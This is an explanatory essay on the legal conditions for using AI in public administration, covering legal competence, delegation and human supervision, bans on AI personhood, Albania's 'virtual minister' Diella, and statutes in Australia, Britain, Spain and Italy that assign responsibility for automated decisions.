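# Human supervision and defined competence as conditions for using AI in public administration

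## What it means for an AI system to take part in public administration

Public administration is the part of government that applies the law to particular people and cases. Its staff issue passports, assess taxes, award benefits, and allow or refuse building work. Many public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort applications, summarise files, score risks and, in some programmes, settle cases that no official has read. Two conditions recur in the legal standards for such uses. A law must give the public body the power it exercises through the system and set the limits of that power in advance, and people must supervise the system well enough to correct or stop it.

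### Powers, offices and decisions

A tax office, unlike a shop, can send a bill that the recipient must pay whether or not she agrees. This ability to change a person's rights or duties without her consent is public power, and the bodies that hold it are public authorities. The Council of Europe's handbook *The Administration and You* (2024) counts as a public authority any body that public law sets up to provide a public service or act in the public interest. It also includes private bodies where they hold public power.

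Inside an authority, power belongs to offices, which are positions that carry legal powers and duties regardless of who fills them. When the head of a town's parking department retires, she can no longer issue permits, but her successor can. Lawyers use the word "competence" for the legal power of a public body or official to decide a given kind of matter, not for skill. The parking department has competence over parking permits in its own town, but not over permits in the next town or over planning.

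A competence also has a purpose. The Council of Europe gives the example of a village mayor who refuses a licence for a new bar because he owns the existing one. The mayor may well have the power to refuse licences, but the law did not grant it to protect his own bar. His refusal is unlawful even if a proper reason would have led to the same result.

Delegation lets someone else exercise a competence within limits the law sets. For example, a council with the power to grant planning consent might let a planning officer approve small house extensions but reserve decisions on tower blocks for its own committee. The council still holds the competence even though the officer exercises part of it.

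Administrative decisions differ in how much they leave to the official. A resident's parking permit is usually rule-bound, because the law fixes the outcome if the applicant lives in the zone, has registered the car there and has paid the fee. Planning consent for an extension that would darken a neighbour's kitchen is usually discretionary, because the official may choose between several lawful answers. A benefit claim tends to mix the two, since the official may have to compare income with a threshold and also judge whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Even the income comparison depends on facts that may need judgement, such as whether two people who share a flat live as a couple.

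The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal statutes, treats both discretion and evaluative judgement as warning signs in its guidance *Automated decision making* (2025). The more human thinking a decision requires, the riskier it is to automate.

### Three roles for an AI system

In a hypothetical case, Marta has lost her job and applies for housing support. She attaches payslips, a lease, and a letter explaining that she missed a job-centre appointment because her son was in hospital. Under the scheme's rules, a claimant who misses an appointment loses a month's payment unless they had a good reason.

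In the first role, the system prepares the file. It reads the monthly income from the payslips, checks the address on the lease against the population register and gives the official a one-page summary. The official then works out what Marta should get. In the second role, the system also recommends an outcome. The same page ends with "grant, less one month for the missed appointment", and the official accepts or changes that. Both roles are decision support because a person makes the decision. In the third role, the system decides. It applies the deduction, sends the letter and starts the payments, and nobody has read about the hospital. This is an automated decision, meaning that it takes effect without a person having considered the individual case.

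The Council of Europe uses a coarser division, between partially and fully automated decisions, which puts preparing a case and recommending an outcome in one group. They are worth separating because an official who receives a recommendation starts from an answer rather than from the facts in the file. Preparation also carries risk, since if a summary leaves out a relevant document, such as a hospital letter, even a conscientious official will decide the case on incomplete facts.

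The third role already exists and has gone wrong much as Marta's example suggests. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation into automatic decisions that cancelled job seekers' income support without considering their circumstances. The subtitle of the notice about it in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* refers to a law that changes while the system does not.

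The difference between recommending and deciding is clear in principle but harder to see in an office where an official approves recommendations all day. The US federal personnel agency, OPM, tries to draw the line for recruitment in *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*. In its view, an AI output generally stops being a principal basis for a decision when a suitable official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The agency adds that human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the stricter category. A signature under a recommendation therefore proves little, because the test depends on the work the official did before signing.

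Official figures on how widely governments use AI in decisions about individuals rely on the same distinction. The White House budget office's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires US agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. According to the legal briefing *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, this means AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, binding, material or significant effect on people. Civilian agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. About half of the listed uses (1,818) had reached deployment or a pilot, according to the Global Government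 Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

The figure of 445 high-impact uses is less reliable than it appears. Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label after the definition changed. The old definition covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the label no longer applied because the output was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop also found substantial variation in how agencies disclose high-impact uses. Some systems with the label do not rule on anyone's rights. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported 215 of the 445, included a voice bot for its call centre.

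International figures are coarser still. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reports that 27 of 36 member countries had AI in public services in 2025, up from 22 of 33 two years earlier. The survey behind it lacks Germany and the United States, and it counts a country that runs a single enquiry chatbot the same as one that automates benefits. The same survey also covers a use closer to Marta's file. In 15 of the 36 countries, government uses generative AI, the kind that writes text, in the preparing role, to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions. None of these sources gives the number of decisions about individuals that an AI system recommended or took.

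### The kinds of system in use

A role describes where a system sits in the procedure, but two systems in the same role can still differ in ways that matter to Marta. A "recommendation" may be a single risk score or several paragraphs of fluent argument. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts systems into five classes by how they are built. It puts two systems in separate classes only when the technical difference affects a public value, for instance whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic. A change that only makes predictions more accurate does not create a new class.

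Hand-coded systems follow rules written by programmers. The platforms that check eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California work this way, and their failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly or that distorted the policy. Anyone with access can read the rules, but a person may be unable to follow how thousands of them interact. A readable rule can also discriminate. For example, one that refuses a benefit to people out of work for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave. Scholars disagree over whether to call these systems AI, but governments commonly use them. The OECD analysed 200 government uses for *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* and found long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and little generative AI.

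Predictive scores come from models that learn patterns from past cases, which the typology divides into two classes. In a glass-box system, experts can still read what the model learned. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and an auditor can look up how much each factor adds to the score. In a black-box system, even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the logic, so auditors have to feed it test cases and examine the results. The example given is a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on ten years of CVs and scrapped after it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports, a bias that was not contained in any single rule.

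An outside company usually trains general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, on a broad range of material. The public body then adapts the model to its task, often just by writing instructions. This makes the system easy to adopt, but it also shifts much of the control to the supplier. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot without enough testing on local law, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Unlike a score, a chatbot can also give persuasive reasons for its output when asked, but nothing guarantees that those reasons reflect how the system produced it.

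Agentic systems carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Most are general-purpose models that developers have connected to tools, such as databases or other software. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot. Its developers are rebuilding it around a language model that can query the state's data systems, and they want it to eventually coordinate the agents of different government bodies.

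Rystrøm and colleagues argue that findings about accountability for chatbots do not transfer to this last class. If Marta's official asks a chatbot for a summary, the official sees the text before anything happens and can discard it. An agentic system told to complete the claim might query the register, write to the landlord to confirm the lease, get no reply, mark the lease as unverified and close the file. An official who reviews the outcome can reopen the claim, but the landlord has already learned that his tenant applied for support. Checking the final output comes too late to prevent that disclosure, so supervisors would need to watch the process as it runs and be able to interrupt it.

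This argument is based on how the systems work and lacks field evidence. The paper examines 91 much-cited publications on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen studied black-box systems, eleven studied general-purpose ones, and none studied an agentic system; fifty gave too little detail to tell what they had studied. The paper acknowledges that selecting by citations favors older research, so the sample may have missed some studies of agents. It also accepts that some older findings carry over, provided the original study stated what kind of system it tested. Still, anyone who cites the existing literature to show that officials can keep an agentic system in check is mostly citing work on other kinds of systems.

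### Why legality and accountability

The first condition comes from legality, the principle that public bodies have only the powers the law gives them. In *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, states that a basic element of the rule of law is that the law defines the powers of public authorities. Officials need authorisation to act and must stay within its limits. The Commission applies this principle to AI, stating that the law must regulate any use of AI systems by public authorities. The checklist is a guide for assessing a country and is not binding.

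National law is less settled. The Australian drafting guidance requires express legislative authority where a system itself makes an administrative decision. According to the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), public law in England and Wales developed to hold human officials accountable, and it remains unclear whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject, and its government asked for a review in April 2026, as the New Zealand Law Commission announced in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

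The second condition is accountability, which means that someone must be able to explain a decision to the person it affects and bear the consequences if it was wrong. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, a machine itself cannot be accountable for its malfunctions, so the law should treat a decision made through an algorithmic system as if public officials had made it.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain why the chain of responsibility has to end with a human. Officials accept narrow duties and limits on their freedom to follow their own convictions in return for secure careers and little personal blame for work that stays within the rules. This arrangement holds because officials care about things that superiors and courts can take away, such as rank, income and liberty, and because the chain of responsibility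 ends with elected politicians. An AI system has no career to lose, so it cannot be held to the arrangement in the same way.

Some theorists fear that AI will create an accountability gap, in which a decision causes harm and no one can properly answer for it. Schmitz and Bryson deny that this has to happen. They argue that when responsibility is lost, someone has designed the institution or the technology badly, and that a public body can use AI as a tool if it keeps clear human lines of responsibility and lets its staff verify the system's work. They acknowledge that AI is becoming harder to treat as a tool as suppliers market general-purpose and agentic products. They also note that officials with differing moral outlooks question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. An administration that hands much of these officials' work to AI may lose some of that resistance, even if responsibility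 remains clear.

Human supervision has to mean more than an official's name on a letter, because an official can hardly answer for a decision that she could neither understand nor change. Here, supervision means the arrangements by which people can understand, check, correct and stop a system's work. The responsible official is the named person or office that is legally answerable for a decision in which the authority used the system.

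Capability is what an AI system can technically do, and Schmitz and Bryson note predictions that it may soon extend to the vast majority of tasks that people now perform in public bodies. Competence is the legal authority to decide, and a system does not gain it by becoming more capable. A retired judge who knows planning law better than anyone at the town hall cannot grant her neighbour consent for an extension, but a mediocre planning officer in his first week can if the council has delegated that power to him. High accuracy may be a good reason for a legislature to authorise automated decisions of some kind, but until it does, even a system that assessed every housing claim flawlessly could only offer advice. Nor does a title, such as that of the virtual minister Albania announced in 2025, settle what its holder may lawfully decide.

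## Which public offices are closed to AI

Before a legislature decides how much work to give an AI system, it has to decide whether the system could hold public office or only work for someone who does. Most legal systems already keep AI out of office, though few laws mention AI explicitly. The usual rules on who may be a mayor or a minister describe a human being, and since 2022 four American states have also banned treating AI as a legal person. These rules prevent an AI system from standing for office in its own name, but they do much less about a human office-holder who does whatever a chatbot recommends, or a government that gives a program a grand title and no legal power.

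### Rules that assume a human being

Ohio's constitution reserves public office, elected or appointed, for people with the qualifications of an elector, meaning someone who may vote. An elector must be an American citizen, at least eighteen years old and resident in the state. A language model meets none of these conditions, although they were not written with software in mind. Countries grant citizenship to people, usually through birth, descent or naturalisation. A model has a release date, but that is not really an age in the sense the drafters meant. It also has no particular place of residence, since copies of it may run in several data centres at once.

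Many offices also begin with an oath. A chatbot can produce the words, but an oath matters because the person who takes it can suffer consequences for breaking it, such as disgrace or removal from office.

Rules of this kind are convenient for legislators because they do not require a definition of AI, which would soon be out of date, or a position on whether a machine could think or feel. They also apply regardless of how capable an AI system is.

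The law tends to be less explicit about junior posts. A statute on a planning board might provide only that the minister appoints five members. A court would very probably infer that "member" means a human, since the same statute is likely to mention members' salaries, resignations and conflicts of interest. Advisory roles often have no eligibility rules. A cabinet that consults an AI system at every meeting has not appointed it to any office, so an opponent has no appointment to challenge.

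### Bans on AI personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own land and sign contracts. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Idaho passed the first American law denying it to AI. The main dispute at the time was over personhood for nature, and the law also excludes environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, describe AI as almost an afterthought in these early bills. They count four enacted bans, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, and similar bills in twelve states since 2022.

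In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to a river. Three months later, a state representative proposed a bill to deny legal status to nonhuman entities, including AI, atmospheric gases and the weather, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill's list of entities came from Utah. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including bodies of water and plants. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or those of a person other than an individual.

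Of the enacted bans, Tennessee's has the clearest connection with elections. Its sponsors cited chatbots on ballots, in Wyoming and abroad, as one of their reasons (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). They originally wanted to exclude AI from the legal meaning of "person", "life" and "natural persons", but the official summary of the law enacted in April 2026 mentions only "person". According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, "person" now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine throughout the Tennessee Code. The House vote was 93 to 2.

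Neither the Utah section nor the Tennessee definition mentions public office, but both affect it indirectly. Where a Tennessee statute opens a post to any "person" who meets certain conditions, an AI system no longer qualifies, because the definition excludes it from the meaning of "person". Utah's code forbids recognising an AI system as having the legal rights of an individual, so a court there could not uphold its right to stand for election. The older eligibility rules already had most of these effects. Alexander and Caviola see little immediate impact from the bans, since AI has no rights under existing law. They think the main effect is to stop judges from developing such rights case by case.

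Personhood is a poor test for public office. Tennessee law treats companies as persons for some purposes, but a company cannot be governor. A ten-year-old is also a person, but is too young for the office. A state could likewise give AI systems a limited legal status, so that they could hold insurance or pay damages, without making them eligible to be mayor.

Ohio's pending bill comes closer to an express bar on holding a position. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prohibit an AI system from being an officer, director or manager, or holding a similar position, in any "corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". Any attempt to appoint one would be void. The bill would also declare AI nonsentient for all purposes of state law and bar it from marrying, owning property or bearing liability. The clause on officers could arguably apply to city government, because Ohio's cities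 are legally municipal corporations and a mayor is an officer of one. But the list of roles is drawn from company law, and Strohacker (2025), in the legislature's summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, takes it to mean a leadership position in a business entity. Adding the term "public office" would make it clearer that the clause covers mayors.

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025. In late November 2026 it was still in a House committee, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and it lapses unless both chambers pass it before the legislature's two-year term ends in December. Claggett's reasons are partly religious, since he holds that only humans bear the image of God. He also worries that defendants will blame their software. Courts should be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed,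 not some machine that somebody hid behind", he told News From The States in *What’s Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*.

Critics of these laws mostly accept that worry but object to the remedy. Tony Rost notes in The Regulatory Review that none of the bans expires or provides for scientific review. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He proposes that bans lapse after ten years unless the legislature renews them, or that legislators be required to reconsider them if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law on other grounds. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the group argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional on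 its face. The case was pending when Rost wrote in June 2026.

A legislature that only wants to keep AI out of public office can leave much of this dispute unresolved. Alexander and Caviola recommend narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on AI voting, over a general ban on AI personhood. By the same reasoning, a legislature could reserve a given office for natural persons without deciding what goes on inside a machine.

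### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government announced an AI minister, Diella, without claiming that it met the eligibility rules. Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. That September, President Bajram Begaj signed one decree appointing Edi Rama as prime minister and another appointing his cabinet. The Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported the creation of a virtual ministry, led by Diella, to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. But the cabinet decree of 15 September makes Rama himself responsible for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister, according to Top Channel's *Ministrja Diella mbetet pjesë e qeverisë, Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e opozitës* (2026).

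Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant passages of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute. They said this intruded on the powers of other constitutional bodies and bypassed the guarantees for appointing a minister. The Court examined the case on the basis of written documents in May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October.

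Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) carries the text of the Constitutional Court's decision, announced that day. The Court noted that it had never dealt with AI before. It considered three grounds of jurisdiction in Article 131 of the constitution and found that none allowed it to review the decrees.

One ground covers normative acts, which lay down general rules. The Court held that the disputed wording had a legal effect on one individual, the prime minister, and did not by itself create any powers or structures. The deputies lost as a result, but the holding also undercut the government's publicity, because if the decrees created no structure, Albania has no AI ministry in law.

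The Court can also settle disputes over competence between branches of the state. It defined these disputes fairly broadly, to cover any case where one body's act can affect the constitutional sphere of another, even if the bodies concerned do not admit to a conflict. But the deputies had no standing to raise such a dispute, because they were neither a party to it nor directly harmed by it. This leaves an awkward gap, because the body with most reason to complain about a ministry created by decree is perhaps parliament, which acts through the majority that supports the government.

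The last ground concerned the eligibility of constitutional office-holders, including ministers. The Court found that, whatever the decrees called Diella, there was no actual office-holder whose eligibility or appointment it could review. The full reasoning appeared on 9 November. As quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges describe the virtual minister as an AI program that is not a natural person, has no legal capacity and cannot act independently in law. The rules on eligibility, incompatible posts and verifying an appointment therefore do not apply to it. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, assets or legal responsibility of its own.

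The deputies wanted the rules on ministers to apply to Diella so that it would fail them. On the Court's reasoning, the lack of legal capacity that would disqualify Diella from office also meant that the rules did not apply to it, because they cover only candidates and Diella was never legally a candidate. An opposition that objects only to the title needs a different rule, such as one on what a government may call a minister.

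The judges stated, however, that the use of a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, a limit they derived from the rule of law and the principle of legality. The Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the statement also covered responsibility and accountability. Because the Court rejected the case on jurisdictional grounds, it did not apply this principle to any particular tender. A losing bidder could still cite the principle against an award that no authorised official had made.

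Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to Zëri, they argued that the Court should have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional, so they must have thought that it could rule on the merits. Two points support their position. If a decree changes nothing in law, it is hard to see why it should mention a minister at all. Citizens who hear that an AI runs procurement also may not know that a named human has to answer for it.

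In the ruling, the judges describe Diella as an instrument for processing data in procurement and tendering procedures. This is a supporting role, even if the data greatly affect who wins, and it is far smaller than the title of minister suggests. Nothing in the description gives Diella the power to award a contract.

### Candidates who promise to obey an AI

The Wyoming case that worried Tennessee's legislators was Victor Miller's 2024 campaign for mayor of Cheyenne, the state capital. Miller promised to leave the decisions to VIC, a bot he had built with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector, which an AI bot cannot be. Miller could be one, and the ballot listed his name, not the bot's. He won 327 of the 11,036 votes in the August primary, or about 3 per cent.

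Miller's candidacy illustrates the proxy problem. Eligibility rules apply to the person who takes the oath and signs the papers, and Miller would have met them all. He was a citizen, an adult and a resident, and he was open about his plan. Had he won, Cheyenne would have had a lawful human mayor, but an AI system would have made the decisions. A ban on AI personhood would not have prevented this, because Miller could have followed VIC's recommendations without anyone recognising it as a person. The Ohio bill's clause on officers would not have applied either, because Miller, a human, would have held the office.

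In the same summer, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve" and received 179 votes. An AI avatar talked to voters and gathered their views, a panel of people scored the resulting policies, and Endacott undertook to vote accordingly. The AI was meant to carry constituents' wishes to their representative, so the scheme raises familiar questions about who takes part in a consultation and who sums up the results. Miller, by contrast, asked voters to let VIC govern, although they had no good way of knowing its preferences.

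A legislature might try to outlaw the promise itself, but the line would be very hard to draw. Politicians promise to follow their party, their conscience, an opinion poll or a panel of economists, and no election law forbids it. One mayor might ask a chatbot for a second opinion, another might adopt its drafts after a quick read, and a third might copy out its answers, yet all three would hold office lawfully. Miller announced his plan, but the third mayor could keep quiet about it, and a rule against announcing such plans would mainly lead candidates to hide them.

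Another approach is to give a legislator's promise to obey an AI no legal force. Germany's constitution already frees members of its parliament from orders and instructions and makes them subject only to their conscience. Under a rule like that, a member could break such a promise without penalty. The rule protects the member's freedom to disagree with the AI, but the member could still choose to obey it every time.

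The remaining option is to regulate how office-holders use their power, including whether they may let an AI system exercise it for them. Such a rule governs delegation rather than eligibility. It also covers more cases, because it applies to officials who never mentioned AI while campaigning and to the far larger number who never campaigned.

The Cheyenne case also exposed a dependence on the supplier that no election officer could have checked. OpenAI took action against VIC during the campaign because the company's rules prohibited using its models for political campaigning. The company could also have withdrawn a mayor's source of decisions, or changed those decisions with a software update, without voters having a say. A mayor who has promised never to decide for himself is in a worse position than one whose human adviser resigns or changes her mind, because the latter can carry on without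 her.

### Whether the bar is justified

So far, AI is barred from public office mostly by old wording written without AI in mind. That is a weak basis for the bar if AI systems become better at much of the work, which raises the question of whether a legislature would have good reasons to adopt such a bar today.

The most obvious objection is that voters should decide. If a majority in Cheyenne had wanted VIC, a rule that kept it off the ballot would have overruled them in the name of democracy. This objection has some force, but election law already overrules voters who prefer a seventeen-year-old or a foreigner. The harder issue is what voters would be consenting to, because an election also gives the winner power over people who voted the other way, and they can reasonably ask for reasons they can follow. The philosopher John Danaher made this point in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016),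 where "algocracy" means government that algorithms organise and constrain. He argues that a public decision needs more than a good result to be legitimate. The people it affects should be able to understand how it was made and take part in it, and algorithmic systems may become too complex for that even when they decide well.

Danaher's argument does not depend on AI being worse than humans, so progress in AI does not refute it. It may become more pressing as the systems improve, because people are more tempted to defer to a system with a better record. But the argument does not justify barring AI from government entirely. Human ministers also decide for reasons they hide or do not know themselves, and a simple published rule run by a computer may be easier to understand than the habits of a planning department. The argument is strongest against opaque systems in offices with wide discretion,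 where citizens have no rule to check the result against.

Replacing a hundred procurement officers with one AI system may well remove many small opportunities for bribery, but it also creates a very large one. Anyone who wants to steer a contract can bribe the people who choose the system's criteria, supply its data or control its updates, and fewer colleagues are around to notice. Supporters of AI officials often start from corruption, because a program has no relatives to favour and nothing to gain from a bribe. The Albanian government presented Diella as a way to clean up public tenders, but prosecutors have investigated the state agency that built it over suspected tender rigging.

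A related argument for AI officials is based on skill, since a system might read every planning file in a city overnight and forget none of them. But skill does not confer authority, and an official can use the system's skill while keeping her post. This reply is weakest when the official adds only delay, which may be true of some rule-bound decisions. It is much stronger for a mayor or a minister, whose work is largely choosing between aims that citizens value differently. A system can estimate how many homes and trees a plan would produce, but expertise cannot settle how to weigh homes against trees.

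The next argument for a bar is usually that an AI system cannot be punished, since it has no career or liberty to lose. Alexander and Caviola think this may change for advanced agents, meaning systems that pursue their own goals. Such an agent would need money or computing power, so a court could deter it by threatening to take them away, much as a fine deters a company. They add that corporate deterrence works through humans who fear prison or angry shareholders, and that much more research is needed on whether legal incentives would influence an AI system at all. Even if they did, people also want somebody to answer to them when an official abuses her power, and cutting off a server's electricity does little to meet that demand.

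The difficulty of removal is a less convincing reason to bar AI from public office than it first appears, because switching off a program is easier than impeaching a president, provided that the right people control the switch. Removal could become harder if an AI system formally held an office, since the protections that keep a government from dismissing an inconvenient judge would then protect the software. A system that merely assists an official has no tenure, and the official can stop using it at any time. Keeping AI out of office therefore makes it easier to withdraw, and this reason for the bar does not depend on any view about machine minds.

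The last argument concerns the equality of citizens. In a democracy the people who govern are drawn from those they govern. A mayor pays the local tax she raises and drives on the roads she is responsible for repairing, and any of her neighbours may stand against her at the next election. None of this is true of an AI system, which can also exist in any number of copies. Alexander and Caviola warn that if AI systems could vote, one company might concentrate political power in its own hands by creating a vast number of digital voters. The same danger applies to public office, perhaps more simply. If fifty towns elected the same model, one supplier's update could change policy in all fifty overnight without any of their voters having chosen the change. Alexander and Caviola also suggest that taking part in democratic life might bring AI agents closer to human civic norms, but there is no evidence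 for this yet, and it would be reckless to start testing it in a mayor's office.

These arguments support a firm bar on AI in elected and ministerial office, where discretion is wide and the link to voters matters most. A legislature could enact one by reserving named offices for natural persons and declaring any other appointment void, as the Ohio bill would for companies. Adding the review date that Rost wants would carry little risk, because the rule does not depend on whether AI is conscious. The arguments from discretion and equality are much weaker for a clerk who applies fixed criteria to parking permits. For that job, it is more useful to ask which decisions the clerk's office may leave to a machine.

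## Who holds the legal power when an AI system is used

A clerk who issues parking permits usually does so under someone else's legal power. A statute gives the power to the council, the council lets the head of the parking department exercise it, and the clerk acts in the head's name. Anyone who wants to add an AI system to this chain has to establish whom the statute names, whether that holder may delegate the power, and if so to whom and in what form. They also have to establish whether the system's output is legally a decision or only a step towards one. That last question settled whether an Australian taxpayer still owed most of a $335,000 interest charge.

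### From the statute to the desk

The taxpayer's case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), also shows how long the chain of authority can be. Australian tax law lets the Commissioner of Taxation waive the interest on a late tax bill. No single person could deal with every request, so the Commissioner had delegated the power to whoever held the office of Deputy Commissioner, and an official in Hobart had authority to exercise it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The official wrongly believed that a more senior colleague had to approve any waiver above $75,000, but in law he could have waived the whole sum himself. An auditor who wants to know who holds a power should therefore read the delegation as well as ask the staff.

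Delegation clauses typically list the people who may receive a power, such as an officer, an employee or a committee. A program is none of these, so an ordinary power to delegate probably does not cover it. Australia's drafters demand express authority, which removes that doubt, most recently in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). But a department needs no statute to automate an office task like sorting a minister's letters, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper on reforming Australian law.

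According to the same paper, Australian courts generally take a decision to be something final, or at least something that settles the matter in practice. A conclusion reached along the way does not usually count. In Marta's housing claim, the system's figure for her monthly income would be such a conclusion, and the letter withholding a month's payment would convey the decision.

The line between contributing to a decision and determining it is easy to exploit. For example, the paper classes a recommendation that an official signs without significant analysis of her own as only contributing. The official has therefore made the decision and the system needs no authority, even though it did nearly all the work. The department concedes that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may deserve the same safeguards as an automated decision.

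### Treating the computer's decision as the official's

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, which Parliament added in 2001, lets the head of the department, known as the Secretary, arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The law then treats each of those decisions as the Secretary's own, a legal fiction created by what lawyers call a deeming clause. Every automated refusal therefore has a legal decision-maker whom a claimant can challenge, and a court need not ask whether a person considered the case.

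Deeming does not require the Secretary to know anything about the program. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions, some without any safeguards. Newer ones tend to add conditions. Under a 2024 law on a register of text-message senders, the chair of the communications regulator must publish the fact that a program makes decisions and list the provisions it applies. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* lets a minister arrange for computer programs to take administrative action, but only "under the Secretary's control", so the person who arranges for the program is not the person who must control it.

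OPC wants the legal power to rest ultimately with a named post, usually a minister or the head of an agency. Its note is slightly inconsistent, because it requires a natural person but also accepts an agency that has its own legal personality. Requiring a natural person seems better, because an agency can be sued and can pay, but it cannot explain at a hearing why it trusted the program.

The older British version, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, lets an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make a benefit decision for the Secretary of State. It explicitly allows the computer to decide, so it is not strictly a deeming clause. It removes the doubt that the Law Commission has described about automated decisions in England and Wales, at least for the benefits it lists, including jobseekers' payments, pensions and child support.

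However, the officer is responsible only for the computer's operation. If the designers misread the regulations but the program runs as they intended, the officer could argue that nothing went wrong with its operation. The section also has no exception for decisions that call for judgement. Where a private contractor is already allowed to make a decision for the Secretary of State, the contractor, rather than a civil servant, may be responsible for the computer.

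### Naming the responsible bodies beforehand

In Spain, a public administration that automates its acts must decide in advance which bodies will specify, program, maintain, supervise and, where appropriate, audit the system, and which one will be responsible if someone appeals. An act counts as automated if an administration performs it wholly by electronic means and no public employee intervenes directly. The administration may automate a whole procedure or only single acts within one, according to Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2024). Spain's first rules on automated administration date from 2007 and covered central government, and many regions copied them. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 then made them basic law for public administration (Cerrillo and Velasco, 2025).

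The *Resolución de 28 de octubre de 2024* of the national benefits agency, the Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social, applies these rules to incomplete claims. A program may now send the claimant a letter giving her ten days to supply the missing document. If nothing arrives in time, the program may also issue the decision that treats the claim as withdrawn. An electronic seal replaces the signature. The claimant cannot appeal against the letter, but she can challenge the decision. The notice must name the provincial office responsible for the decision, normally the one where she lives.

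The order names the office responsible for each task. Two departments of the benefits agency write the specifications, each for its own benefits. The social security IT office designs, programs, maintains, supervises, quality-checks and audits the system. Article 41 requires the agency to name a body for each task but does not prevent it from naming the same one for programming and auditing, as it did here. A 2021 decree also requires such orders to establish suitable measures to protect people's rights, but the operative part of this order contains no separate measures, for instance for a claimant who spent the ten days in hospital.

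### Keeping AI in a supporting role

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 rules out what Spain permits, at least for AI. Under article 14, public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions. The person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for any measure or procedure in which the body used AI. People affected must be able to know how the system works and trace its use.

Manganaro (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale ed attività amministrativa, alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*, reads the article as ruling out any final measure that a machine adopts automatically. He hopes the article will end a long dispute over who is responsible for such measures. Italy's highest administrative court had already held in 2019, in a case about a school reform, that an algorithm does not relieve an administration of responsibility, since people choose and enter the data. In June 2025 the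 court required a human contribution that can check, confirm or refute the automated result.

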